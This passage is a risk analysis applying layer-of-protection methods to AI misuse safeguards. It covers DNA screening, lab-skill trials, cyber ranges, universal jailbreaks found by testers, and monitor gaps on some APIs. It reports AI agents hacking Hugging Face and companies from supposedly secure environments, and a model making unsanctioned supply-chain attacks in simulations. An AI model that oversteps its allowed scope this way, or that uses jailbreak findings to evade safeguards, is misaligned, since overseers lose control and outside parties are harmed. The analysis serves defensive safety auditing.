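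Governments can also cut off access without relying on the developer's judgement. The US export controls that followed the Amazon bypass in June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Presumably it could not reliably tell its customers' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls for this. As a layer, the export controls were independent of Anthropic's classifiers and blocked everyone, but an engineer who agreed with Anthropic about the bypass would call the shutdown a spurious trip.

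Verification by a separate body could reasonably earn a credit of 10 against people acting alone, provided someone regularly tests it with false applications and publishes how many succeed. Without that testing, the figure is a guess. There is no good reason to assume a credit above 1 against a state or criminal group that can recruit people with real documents and jobs. In either case, the credit applies only to the path through trusted accounts, and the analyst should combine it with the PFDs of the relaxed safeguards, not the standard ones.

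## What credit do obstacles outside the AI system deserve?

Someone who gets past the AI safeguards still has to carry out the attack. A biological attack takes laboratory skill, materials and equipment, and a cyberattack takes a target with weaknesses that the attacker can exploit. These obstacles stop most people who would like to do harm. But they may not count as independent layers, even though none of them belongs to the AI developer, because the model that gave the attacker dangerous information may also help with the remaining steps.

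### Layer or circumstance?

LOPA treats an obstacle as a layer if somebody designs, maintains and tests it. Any other obstacle is a circumstance, like calm air at the fuel depot, and LOPA counts it as a conditional modifier. AIChE's *When AND When NOT to Use Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers* warns that companies generally can't audit or test modifiers the way they test layers. It advises companies to leave modifiers out if they lack the resources to keep checking that the values hold. Chastain, in *Use and Misuse of Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers*, calls modifiers some of the most contentious factors in LOPA.

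| Obstacle | Who maintains and tests it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory skill | Nobody | Conditional modifier |
| Synthetic DNA | Suppliers that screen orders | Layer, if the supplier must screen and someone tests the screening |
| Other materials and equipment | Varies (export controls cover some) | Usually a conditional modifier |
| A vulnerable computer network | The network's owner | Layer for one named and tested network, otherwise a conditional modifier |

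Whether a modifier belongs in the calculation depends on what the target measures. AIChE advises using modifiers when a company sets a limit on deaths or other harm, and avoiding them when the limit concerns only the size of a release. For an AI system, the equivalent of a release is a dangerous answer. A developer that sets a limit on dangerous answers per year should end the calculation at the answer, while one that sets a limit on attacks also needs to estimate what happens afterwards.

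### The same model may help with the next obstacle

The chance that both the AI safeguards and an outer obstacle fail is

chance that safeguards fail × chance that the obstacle fails once the attacker has the model's help

The credit for an outside obstacle should reflect how well it stops people who have the model's help, but analysts will be inclined to estimate it from past experience, when attackers had no such help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one novice in 100 could complete a laboratory task alone, one in ten could with a capable model's help, and the safeguards let one person in ten through. The unaided figure puts the chance that a novice gets past the safeguards and completes the task at 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The correct answer is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, ten times higher. Because this calculation concerns people who get past the safeguards, the obstacle deserves a credit of only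 10, rather than the 100 it deserves against people the safeguards stop.

An obstacle outside the AI system can become weaker because a classifier missed a jailbreak, whereas a relief valve works just as well after someone ignores an alarm.

The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that rarely refused requests about evading biological screening was nearly an example. Without the production safeguards, it could have helped the same person both with the biology and with getting the materials.

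### How DNA screening works

DNA synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them. Laboratories can also make their own with a benchtop synthesizer. A supplier that screens orders checks who the customer is and compares the sequence with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It then looks into any match and reports concerns it can't resolve.

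Order screening by the supplier is the best candidate for a layer outside the AI system. The supplier examines the order and never sees the conversation with the model, so a prompt that fools a classifier has no effect on the screening. A tester can also send trial orders and count how many the supplier catches.

American policy on screening has changed several times. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010. It revised the guidance in 2023, and an executive order made screening a condition of federal funding. Another order revoked that requirement in mid-2025.

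The White House issued a replacement policy on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and use a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. Their machines must not run any job that such a system has not authorised, except for limited offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

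NIST will also red-team the screening systems and the suppliers, which until now have largely vouched for themselves. In principle, this makes DNA screening easier to audit than most AI safeguards. But NIST's duties depend on funding. Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy. He calls the change real progress but says it is uncertain whether the funding will arrive.

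### AI-redesigned sequences

AI tools can redesign a known protein so that its sequence looks less like the original, which could make it harder for screening software to recognise. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used an open-source AI tool to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems, as heise reports. Thousands got through, according to Microsoft's summary of the study.

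The researchers then worked with the screening providers to update the databases and software. GlobalSpec reports that the systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. Taken at face value, a 3% miss rate gives a credit of about 33.

That figure is an average over designs that the researchers chose, and an attacker would choose different ones. Newer design tools may also produce variants that the updated software handles less well. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considers predicting which new proteins would be dangerous a significant future challenge. But the variants in the study were computer predictions, and nobody knows how many would work. Shipping a protein that doesn't work does not let an attack through, so the miss rate among working designs could be higher or lower than 3%.

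The repair is encouraging in any case, because the people who found this systematic failure worked with the software's owners to correct it. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another approach, Google DeepMind's proof of concept for a watermark in AI-designed proteins, which could help suppliers recognise them. The watermark wouldn't help suppliers recognise designs from tools that don't add it.

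### Orders that nobody has to screen

The new policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal research grant. NTI points out that suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may choose to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, cited by Wang, adds that the policy applies only in the United States and only to new benchtop machines, and that it leaves out ways of making pathogens that don't start with synthetic DNA. Screening earns no credit in scenarios that use those methods.

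Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity. They want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern in realistic red-teaming. Even if the industry meets these goals, the credit will be small. Suppose an attacker picks a company at random, and let c be the share of companies that screen and d the share of dangerous orders those companies catch. Then

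PFD = 1 − c × d

| Companies that screen | Credit if they catch 90% | Credit if they catch 97% | Credit if they catch everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 13 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | 33 | No limit |

At 80% coverage, even perfect software would earn a credit of only 5, so widening coverage helps much more than improving the software. The table is also optimistic, because an attacker who knows which companies don't screen will go to one of them, making the PFD 1. Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which providers are lax. This conflicts a little with auditability, since a public list of suppliers that failed NIST's tests would help bad actors. NIST could give analysts an overall miss rate without naming the suppliers.

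Universal screening would be vulnerable to a common cause failure. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them, so if it leaves something out, every supplier may miss the same order. Even so, one good shared list is probably better than many poor ones.

Support for wider coverage is growing. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, security experts and former White House officials called in June for mandatory screening, and bills are before both chambers of Congress. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

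For now, it is safest to give screening no credit against a private buyer who can choose the supplier. If the law covered every supplier and NIST's tests confirmed a 90% detection rate, a credit of 10 would be justified in scenarios where the attacker must buy synthetic DNA.

### Laboratory skill

Laboratory skill is an obstacle that nobody owns or tests, so it can only be a conditional modifier. But researchers can measure how much AI weakens it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial so far. In it, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best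 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The trial is unusually relevant to LOPA because the developers' safety classifiers were off, so it shows how well the obstacle works without them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55% of the other group, and finished that task about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

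So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35.

Models look much more helpful in tests on a computer than in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues note that leading models already outperform experts on benchmarks of laboratory troubleshooting. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline. The contrast suggests that models remove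 the need for knowledge faster than the need for hands-on skill. Some participants in the laboratory also struggled to get accurate answers from the models, but this may become easier as people and models improve.

The table below applies these estimates to the 6.6% who completed the core tasks without AI. The last row is speculative because it assumes that AI will come to help with laboratory work as much as it did with the computer tasks.

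| Effect of AI on the chance of completion | Share who complete the core tasks | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 15 |
| 1.32 times (best estimate) | 8.7% | 12 |
| 2.35 times (top of the range) | 15% | 6.5 |
| 4.16 times (as on the computer tasks) | 27% | 3.7 |

A credit of 10 for lack of skill was therefore reasonable against novices using the models of mid-2025. Real attackers would face obstacles that the trial removed. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and they didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But real attackers could also spend far more than 156 hours, and they would probably be more determined than the average paid volunteer. The modifier is close to 1 for a trained biologist.

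Developers have since replaced all the models in the trial, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst case. An analyst who wants to credit lack of skill as an obstacle for someone using Astra needs a new trial.

### Defended computer networks

A company owns its network defences and can test them, so in a LOPA for that company, a security team that detects and stops intruders could qualify as a layer. An AI developer can't count on any particular defence, because an attacker can look for a weaker target. In the developer's LOPA, the state of the target's defences is therefore a modifier.

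The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures what models can do against simulated networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports on the hardest of these networks, which has stronger security controls than earlier versions and no planted way in. AISI switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, which is the right condition for judging an outer obstacle, as it was in the laboratory trial.

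Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds results from real software and hardware. Both sources compare Astra with its predecessor.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy network | Never succeeded | Succeeded in every completed run |
| Real systems, "Easy" | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, "Medium" | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, "Hard" | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, "Elite" | 0% | 0% |

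GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network on all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The 12 successes imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on that network, so its credit against this model is at most about 1.3. An analyst looking only at GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier result on Zero Energy might have given such a network a large credit.

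The simulation was easier to attack than a well-defended company because nobody was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had acknowledged in July that its simulated networks lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. A good security team might have stopped some of the 12 attacks, and neither Sol nor Astra solved any of Irregular's "Elite" challenges. Strong defences may therefore still deserve credit, but the evidence no longer supports assuming that an ordinary company's defences do.

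Britain's National Cyber Security Centre drew a similar conclusion and urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). For a network owner who uses LOPA, that would mean retesting the defences against a current model while the security team is at work.

### Counting the same obstacle twice

Estimates of how many people might attempt an attack often exclude those who couldn't carry it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year would like to make a biological weapon and one in 20 has the skill. An analyst who counts only serious, capable attackers will start from 50. Multiplying by 0.05 for skill would then give 2.5, which is too low by a factor of 20, because the starting figure already excludes the 950 people without the skill.

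The description of the attacker can introduce the same error. Suppose an analyst starts from the number of persistent novices, OpenAI's main concern in biology. The analyst can still ask how many would succeed with that help, but can't also apply a modifier for the share of attackers who lack training, because everyone in the group lacks it.

AIChE warns of a similar mistake when rating severity. If a company has already rated an accident as less serious because ignition is unlikely, it can't also multiply by the chance of ignition. Likewise, a developer that rates a capability as moderate because few people could use it has already counted the difficulty of using it, and can't count it again.

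Modifiers can also overlap with each other. AIChE notes in its overview of conditional modifiers that analysts can't calculate the probability of injury independently of the probability that someone is present. Skill and access to materials are also connected, because a job in a laboratory provides both. If one person in 20 has the skill and one in 20 has the access, multiplying gives one in 400 with both, but the correct figure is one in 20 if they are the same people.

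### Why the credit needs an expiry date

A relief valve's PFD changes slowly, and inspectors know roughly how fast. But as the Zero Energy results show, an obstacle outside the AI system can lose its credit when a developer releases a new model, even if the obstacle hasn't changed.

If the decline were steady, an analyst could calculate when the credit runs out. Suppose the model's help doubles an attacker's chance of getting past an obstacle every d months. A credit of C then falls to the lowest acceptable value, C_min, after

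d × log₂(C ÷ C_min) months

A credit of 40, with a minimum of 10 and a doubling time of eight months, lasts 16 months. Nobody has measured the doubling time for any of these obstacles, and progress may come in jumps, so an expiry date isn't enough. The credit should also lapse whenever a more capable model appears, including one from another company.

Models that anyone can download further limit the credit that outside obstacles deserve. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that open models might not match the latest jumps in capability as quickly. Once they do, an attacker can get the same help without defeating any hosted model's safeguards, and a PFD based on unaided attackers is out of date for everyone.

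The new DNA screening policy calls for a review at least every four years, and NTI wants Congress to require one every two years. Both intervals may be reasonable for legislation, but they are too long for a credit in LOPA. An analyst could record which model the testers used and, when a better model comes out, withdraw the credit until somebody repeats the test. The new result may be higher, since suppliers can repair their screening software and companies can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses in their networks.

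## Can a claimed failure rate be tested and audited?

Repeating a test for each new model helps only if the test can support the failure rate that the developer claims. The statistics are simple for a safeguard that never fails during testing. If its PFD is p and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which that chance is still 5% is the 95% upper bound:

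upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, an analyst can be fairly confident that the PFD is no higher than 0.01. Supporting a claim of 0.0001 with the same confidence takes 30,000 trials without a failure. A few failures don't rule out a claim, but the developer then needs more trials to support it.

| Claimed PFD | Credit | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
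|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 30 | 47 | 63 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

These are minimums. A safeguard with a true PFD of 0.005, half the claimed 0.01, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A developer should therefore plan a longer test and expect a failure or two. The developer should also fix the length of the test beforehand, because someone who keeps testing until the numbers look good will get a bound that is too low.

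The trials also have to be independent, and test prompts often aren't. Suppose a tester sends 3,000 prompts, made up of 100 variations on each of 30 jailbreak methods. Then

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

where n is the number of prompts, m is the number of variations per method, and r is the correlation between the results of variations on the same method. If r is 0, the 3,000 prompts can support a PFD of 0.001. If r is 0.5, they are worth about 59 trials and can support only 0.05. If each method either always works or never does, they are worth 30. The outside tester who tried 30 public jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 without success may therefore have shown a credit of only about 10, even against public jailbreaks.

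### Why red-team attempts are not a random sample

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered programs that must fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the formula above, confirming that rate by testing would take some 340,000 years without a failure. Running several versions of the program together doesn't avoid the problem, because showing that the versions fail independently would take just as long.

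Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and there is no other evidence that it is reliable, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without a failure is only about one half.

An AI developer who wants a credit of 10 or 100 needs far fewer trials, and can run 30,000 prompts automatically. Making the trials resemble real use is harder, because nobody can sample the jailbreaks that people will invent next year. Engineers testing flight software, by contrast, can record real flights and test the software on similar ones.

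A red team's success rate can be higher or lower than that of future attackers. Professional red-teamers are more skilled than most attackers, and developers often show them how the safeguards responded, so they may succeed more often. But there are few of them, they have limited time, and they may all overlook the same idea. Collecting more prompts from the same people doesn't correct either error. AISI reported in November 2026 that the way testers choose attacks can also make evaluations of monitoring systems misleading.

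Counting attackers instead of prompts can give a more realistic bound. The four private firms that tested Astra's safeguards found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Even if the four were a random sample of skilled teams, the 95% upper bound on the share of such teams that would succeed would be 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 0.53, so the result is compatible with half of them succeeding. To show with the same confidence that no more than one team in ten would succeed, OpenAI would need to test 29 teams and have all of them fail. The four firms are also less independent than a random sample, because OpenAI has worked with them for a long time and they know its policies well. That familiarity helps them find weaknesses to fix, which was their job, but it makes their results a poor basis for estimating a failure rate.

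### What counts as a failure?

In the four firms' tests, OpenAI counted a jailbreak only if it got help that the policies forbid and left the model capable enough to be useful. SecureBio's benchmark counts a failure whenever the model doesn't refuse a request it should have refused. Astra refused 82.9% of those requests, so its safeguards failed about one time in six by SecureBio's definition and not at all by OpenAI's.

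The benchmark is stricter about what it counts, but it gives credit for partial refusals. A panel of AI models judges whether each response really answers the question, and the benchmark counts any response that fails to answer it as a refusal.

Developers are starting to agree on definitions. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum to rate jailbreaks on much the same three factors as Anthropic's scale. The proposed scale resembles CVSS, which security teams use to score software vulnerabilities. A shared scale would let a developer announce before a test which grade will count as a failure.

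### What safety standards allow

Functional safety standards give little help with machine learning. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard from which the process industry's version derives, recommends against using AI to correct faults in any system above SIL 1. A later technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), is more open to AI and sorts AI technology into three classes, but it gives guidance rather than requirements.

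| Class | Can engineers show that it is safe enough? |
|---|---|
| I | Yes, by following existing functional safety standards |
| II | Existing standards don't fully fit, but engineers can identify other suitable methods |
| III | No suitable set of methods is known |

The technical report also considers how a system uses AI. A classifier that blocks answers falls under the most demanding kind of use, because its decision is the safety function. Engineers might argue that a linear probe is simple enough for class II, but a large language model acting as a judge seems to belong in class III.

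The technical report discusses using a simpler conventional system to supervise AI that engineers can't verify directly. That can work for a robot arm, where the supervisor only has to enforce a speed limit. Preventing misuse this way is much harder, because no simple rule can recognise every dangerous question about biology. A conventional program could still enforce limits on accounts or the number of requests.

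ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, that would turn the guidance into requirements. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) calls for the manufacturer to document an argument that the AI is safe, with evidence about its data, training and testing. Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor TR 5469 specifies how many failure-free trials a classifier would need to qualify for a SIL. An analyst who followed the process industry's rules would therefore give the classifier a credit of no more than 10, the limit for automatic protection that doesn't meet IEC 61511, even if it had passed 30,000 trials.

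### Tests of the whole safeguard stack

An outside team that attacks all the safeguards together does not need to multiply separate failure rates. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, adds that answers obtained with the universal jailbreaks the institute had found in every system were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Experts now needed hours rather than minutes to jailbreak the best-protected models, but some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak, even in categories that developers had tried to protect.

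AISI has kept finding universal jailbreaks since then. In GPT-5.5, it found one that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop.

For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as developing exploits, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. AISI had help that ordinary attackers don't get, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the classifiers' labels and the reasoning of the model that decides what to block. An outsider would presumably need longer, but nobody has measured how much.

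OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks on a cybersecurity benchmark under the best jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With blocking on, it completed 10.0% under the same jailbreak. Blocking therefore gets a credit of about 8 against the best attack OpenAI had found. This properly measures blocking as a second layer because the attack had already got past the model's refusals. After OpenAI added countermeasures, the model completed none of the tasks under the same attack.

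Comparisons between developers show much larger differences. The safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be reliably jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks. However, AISI got past safeguards on both of the models that withstood those attacks.

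Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* comes closest to publishing a PFD. For each of 54 models, it gives the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. On chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker facing the 1.4% rate would have about a 50% chance of getting through at least once in 50 attempts. Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions and keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them.

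### Proof tests, regression tests and patches

In a plant, technicians carry out a proof test by triggering a trip on purpose and checking that it works. The test rarely reveals every possible fault. If it reveals a fraction C of them, then

PFD ≈ C × λT/2 + (1 − C) × λL/2

where λ and T are the failure rate and the time between tests, as before, and L is the time until someone replaces the equipment. The earlier trip that breaks 0.02 times a year has a PFD of 0.01 only if its yearly test is perfect. If the test reveals 90% of faults and the trip stays in place for 20 years, the PFD is 0.009 + 0.02 = 0.029, so the tenth of faults that the test misses contributes more than twice as much as all the others.

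AI developers do something similar in regression testing, where they try old jailbreaks on a new version. This can reveal only known weaknesses. When OpenAI tested Astra, jailbreaks reported for earlier models and systematic variations on them produced no qualifying exploits, but new searches still found new jailbreaks.

Regression testing takes little effort and is still worth doing. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a problem that one regression test would have revealed. Attackers with little skill succeeded at least 98% of the time in every domain that FAR.AI tested.

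Red teams and bounty participants look for faults that regression tests miss, and patching those faults quickly limits how long attackers can use them. But a patch doesn't always make the next weakness harder to find. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak that AISI reported in GPT-5.6, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Software engineers record the time between successive discoveries of problems. If the times get longer, the fixes are making the program more reliable. A developer could publish the same record for its safeguards, which would be more informative than saying that all known problems are fixed. AISI's success in every round on GPT-5.6 suggests that the times were not getting much longer.

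### When the model changes

Strictly speaking, every patch or new model resets the count of failure-free trials to zero, because the earlier trials tested a different system. Plants make an exception when technicians replace a part with an identical one, but retraining doesn't qualify because a developer can't tell in advance which refusals will change.

The final version of a safeguard stack may get little testing, as OpenAI's schedule for GPT-5.6 shows. The four private firms began work on June 3, 2026. OpenAI changed the safeguards in response to their findings over the following month and published the system card on July 9, so much of the firms' work applied to earlier versions. Revising safeguards during testing is a good way to improve them, but only tests run after the last change can support a failure rate for the final version.

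OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. In LOPA, a repaired trip gets no credit until technicians have retested it.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI warns in its system cards that scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. An auditor therefore needs an exact version number for the model and for each classifier.

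A developer that updated its classifier weekly and ran 300 automated trials each time would need 15,600 trials a year, which is manageable, but hiring 29 skilled teams every week would not be. Automated tests can therefore be repeated on each new version, while evidence from human experts will nearly always come from a previous one.

### When a layer is switched off

A safeguard that works perfectly when it is on provides no protection when it is off. If a fraction u of demands arrive while a layer is off, then

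effective PFD = u + (1 − u) × PFD

A layer with a PFD of 0.001 that is off for 1% of demands has an effective PFD of about 0.011, so its credit falls from 1,000 to about 91. The 1% is a share of demands, not time, and some systems face most of their demands while the layer is off.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, but they were not active in the evaluation. They therefore get no credit in this scenario, even if their probability of failure on demand (PFD) was very low in public use. This was not an isolated case. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that agents from both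 OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure.

Evaluators have to turn safeguards off to find out what a model is capable of. Plants also bypass trips for maintenance, but they normally require a permit, a time limit and some other protection in the meantime. AISI took an equivalent precaution when it tested whether Astra would attack outside systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. It turned off the classifiers but had other AI models simulate everything Astra could reach, so Astra's actions had no real effect.

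OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the break-in to improve isolation and monitoring. It now monitors all internal use of Astra that involves tools, and the monitoring system alerts people who can stop a job. OpenAI also suspended work that didn't meet the new rules until the work complied.

OpenAI added a monitor to the public product that watches for Astra acting beyond a user's instructions, but doesn't apply it to one of the APIs that businesses use. On another API, OpenAI can't automatically pause certain requests because the system can't link them to each other. OpenAI discloses these limits, and an analyst can allow for them by giving the monitor no credit for stopping an attack through either API.

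### Who can check?

Developers' own tests can produce different results from independent ones. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of cases, and Astra in none. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results may be correct, because the scenarios differed. OpenAI later added a warning to its system card that seeing no failures in a test doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

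Outside testers depend on developers for access, and AISI's access became less certain in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, which had not happened before, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes an official who called this the usual policy for new frontier models. AISI still published results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December, but *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) reports tests with the models' cybersecurity safeguards off, so it can't support a risk-reduction credit for those safeguards.

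People without access have to rely on public summaries, which often leave out what an auditor needs. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of its biology test cases and 80.6% of its cybersecurity cases, but doesn't give the number of cases. The margin of error for the cybersecurity result would be about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 cases and about 8 with 100. The Astra system card also omits the number of attempts the four firms made.

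Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some details private, since a full account of a safeguard's weaknesses would help attackers. This supports confidential audits, and AISI's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) sets out what a developer could show an auditor. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence, plans further assessments after release, and explains why all this is enough. Like LOPA, the principles start from a stated requirement and call for repeated tests. But they are voluntary, and the developer chooses the requirement.

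Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from companies, examine their models through the programming interface or source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the examination. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also agreed to give the Commission's AI Office detailed safety reports, of which they may publish only a summary.

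These powers could make the safeguards auditable in the sense that LOPA requires, although the law doesn't mandate a PFD. To check one, an inspector would need the exact versions tested, the definition of failure, the number of independent attempts and the results. They would also need a log of every change since the test and every period when a safeguard was off. Developers probably have most of this information already, and little of it would help an attacker, apart from the successful attacks.

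## Can the risk be estimated without crediting layers one by one?

Even with all those records, an inspector would still have to combine the layers' failure rates, and multiplying them assumes that the layers fail independently, which AI safeguards mostly don't. The main alternative is to attack all the safeguards together, record how long that takes, and estimate how many people the extra work would stop. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could do this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, the developer argues that expected harm from its AI assistant stays below a set limit. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this safety case as one possible way to connect test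 results to decisions about release.

### From hours of red teaming to expected harm

The safety case covers novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts write requests that such a person would need answered at each stage. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see the requests.

Red-teamers then try to get the answers, using any wording and taking the requests in any order. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the end of the test.

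Account bans need a separate test, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer only tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. If a new account takes four days and a red-teamer would have lost three accounts, the developer adds 12 days. This accounts for the delay that bans cause, which a test of single requests can't measure, although for people who buy accounts on the grey market, bans mostly cost them money more than they delay them.

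The test also has to account for patching realistically. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could work through the whole set of requests in one sitting, while a real novice can use only a few answers a day and might lose the jailbreak to an overnight patch. In the test, the developer therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

The next step is an uplift model, which converts the extra time into a change in expected harm. Suppose a novice with an unguarded model makes Q useful requests a day. With safeguards, r requests take r/Q days of ordinary work plus E(r) days of evasion. After all that time, the novice has the same chance of success as someone who spent only r/Q days with the unguarded model:

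p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

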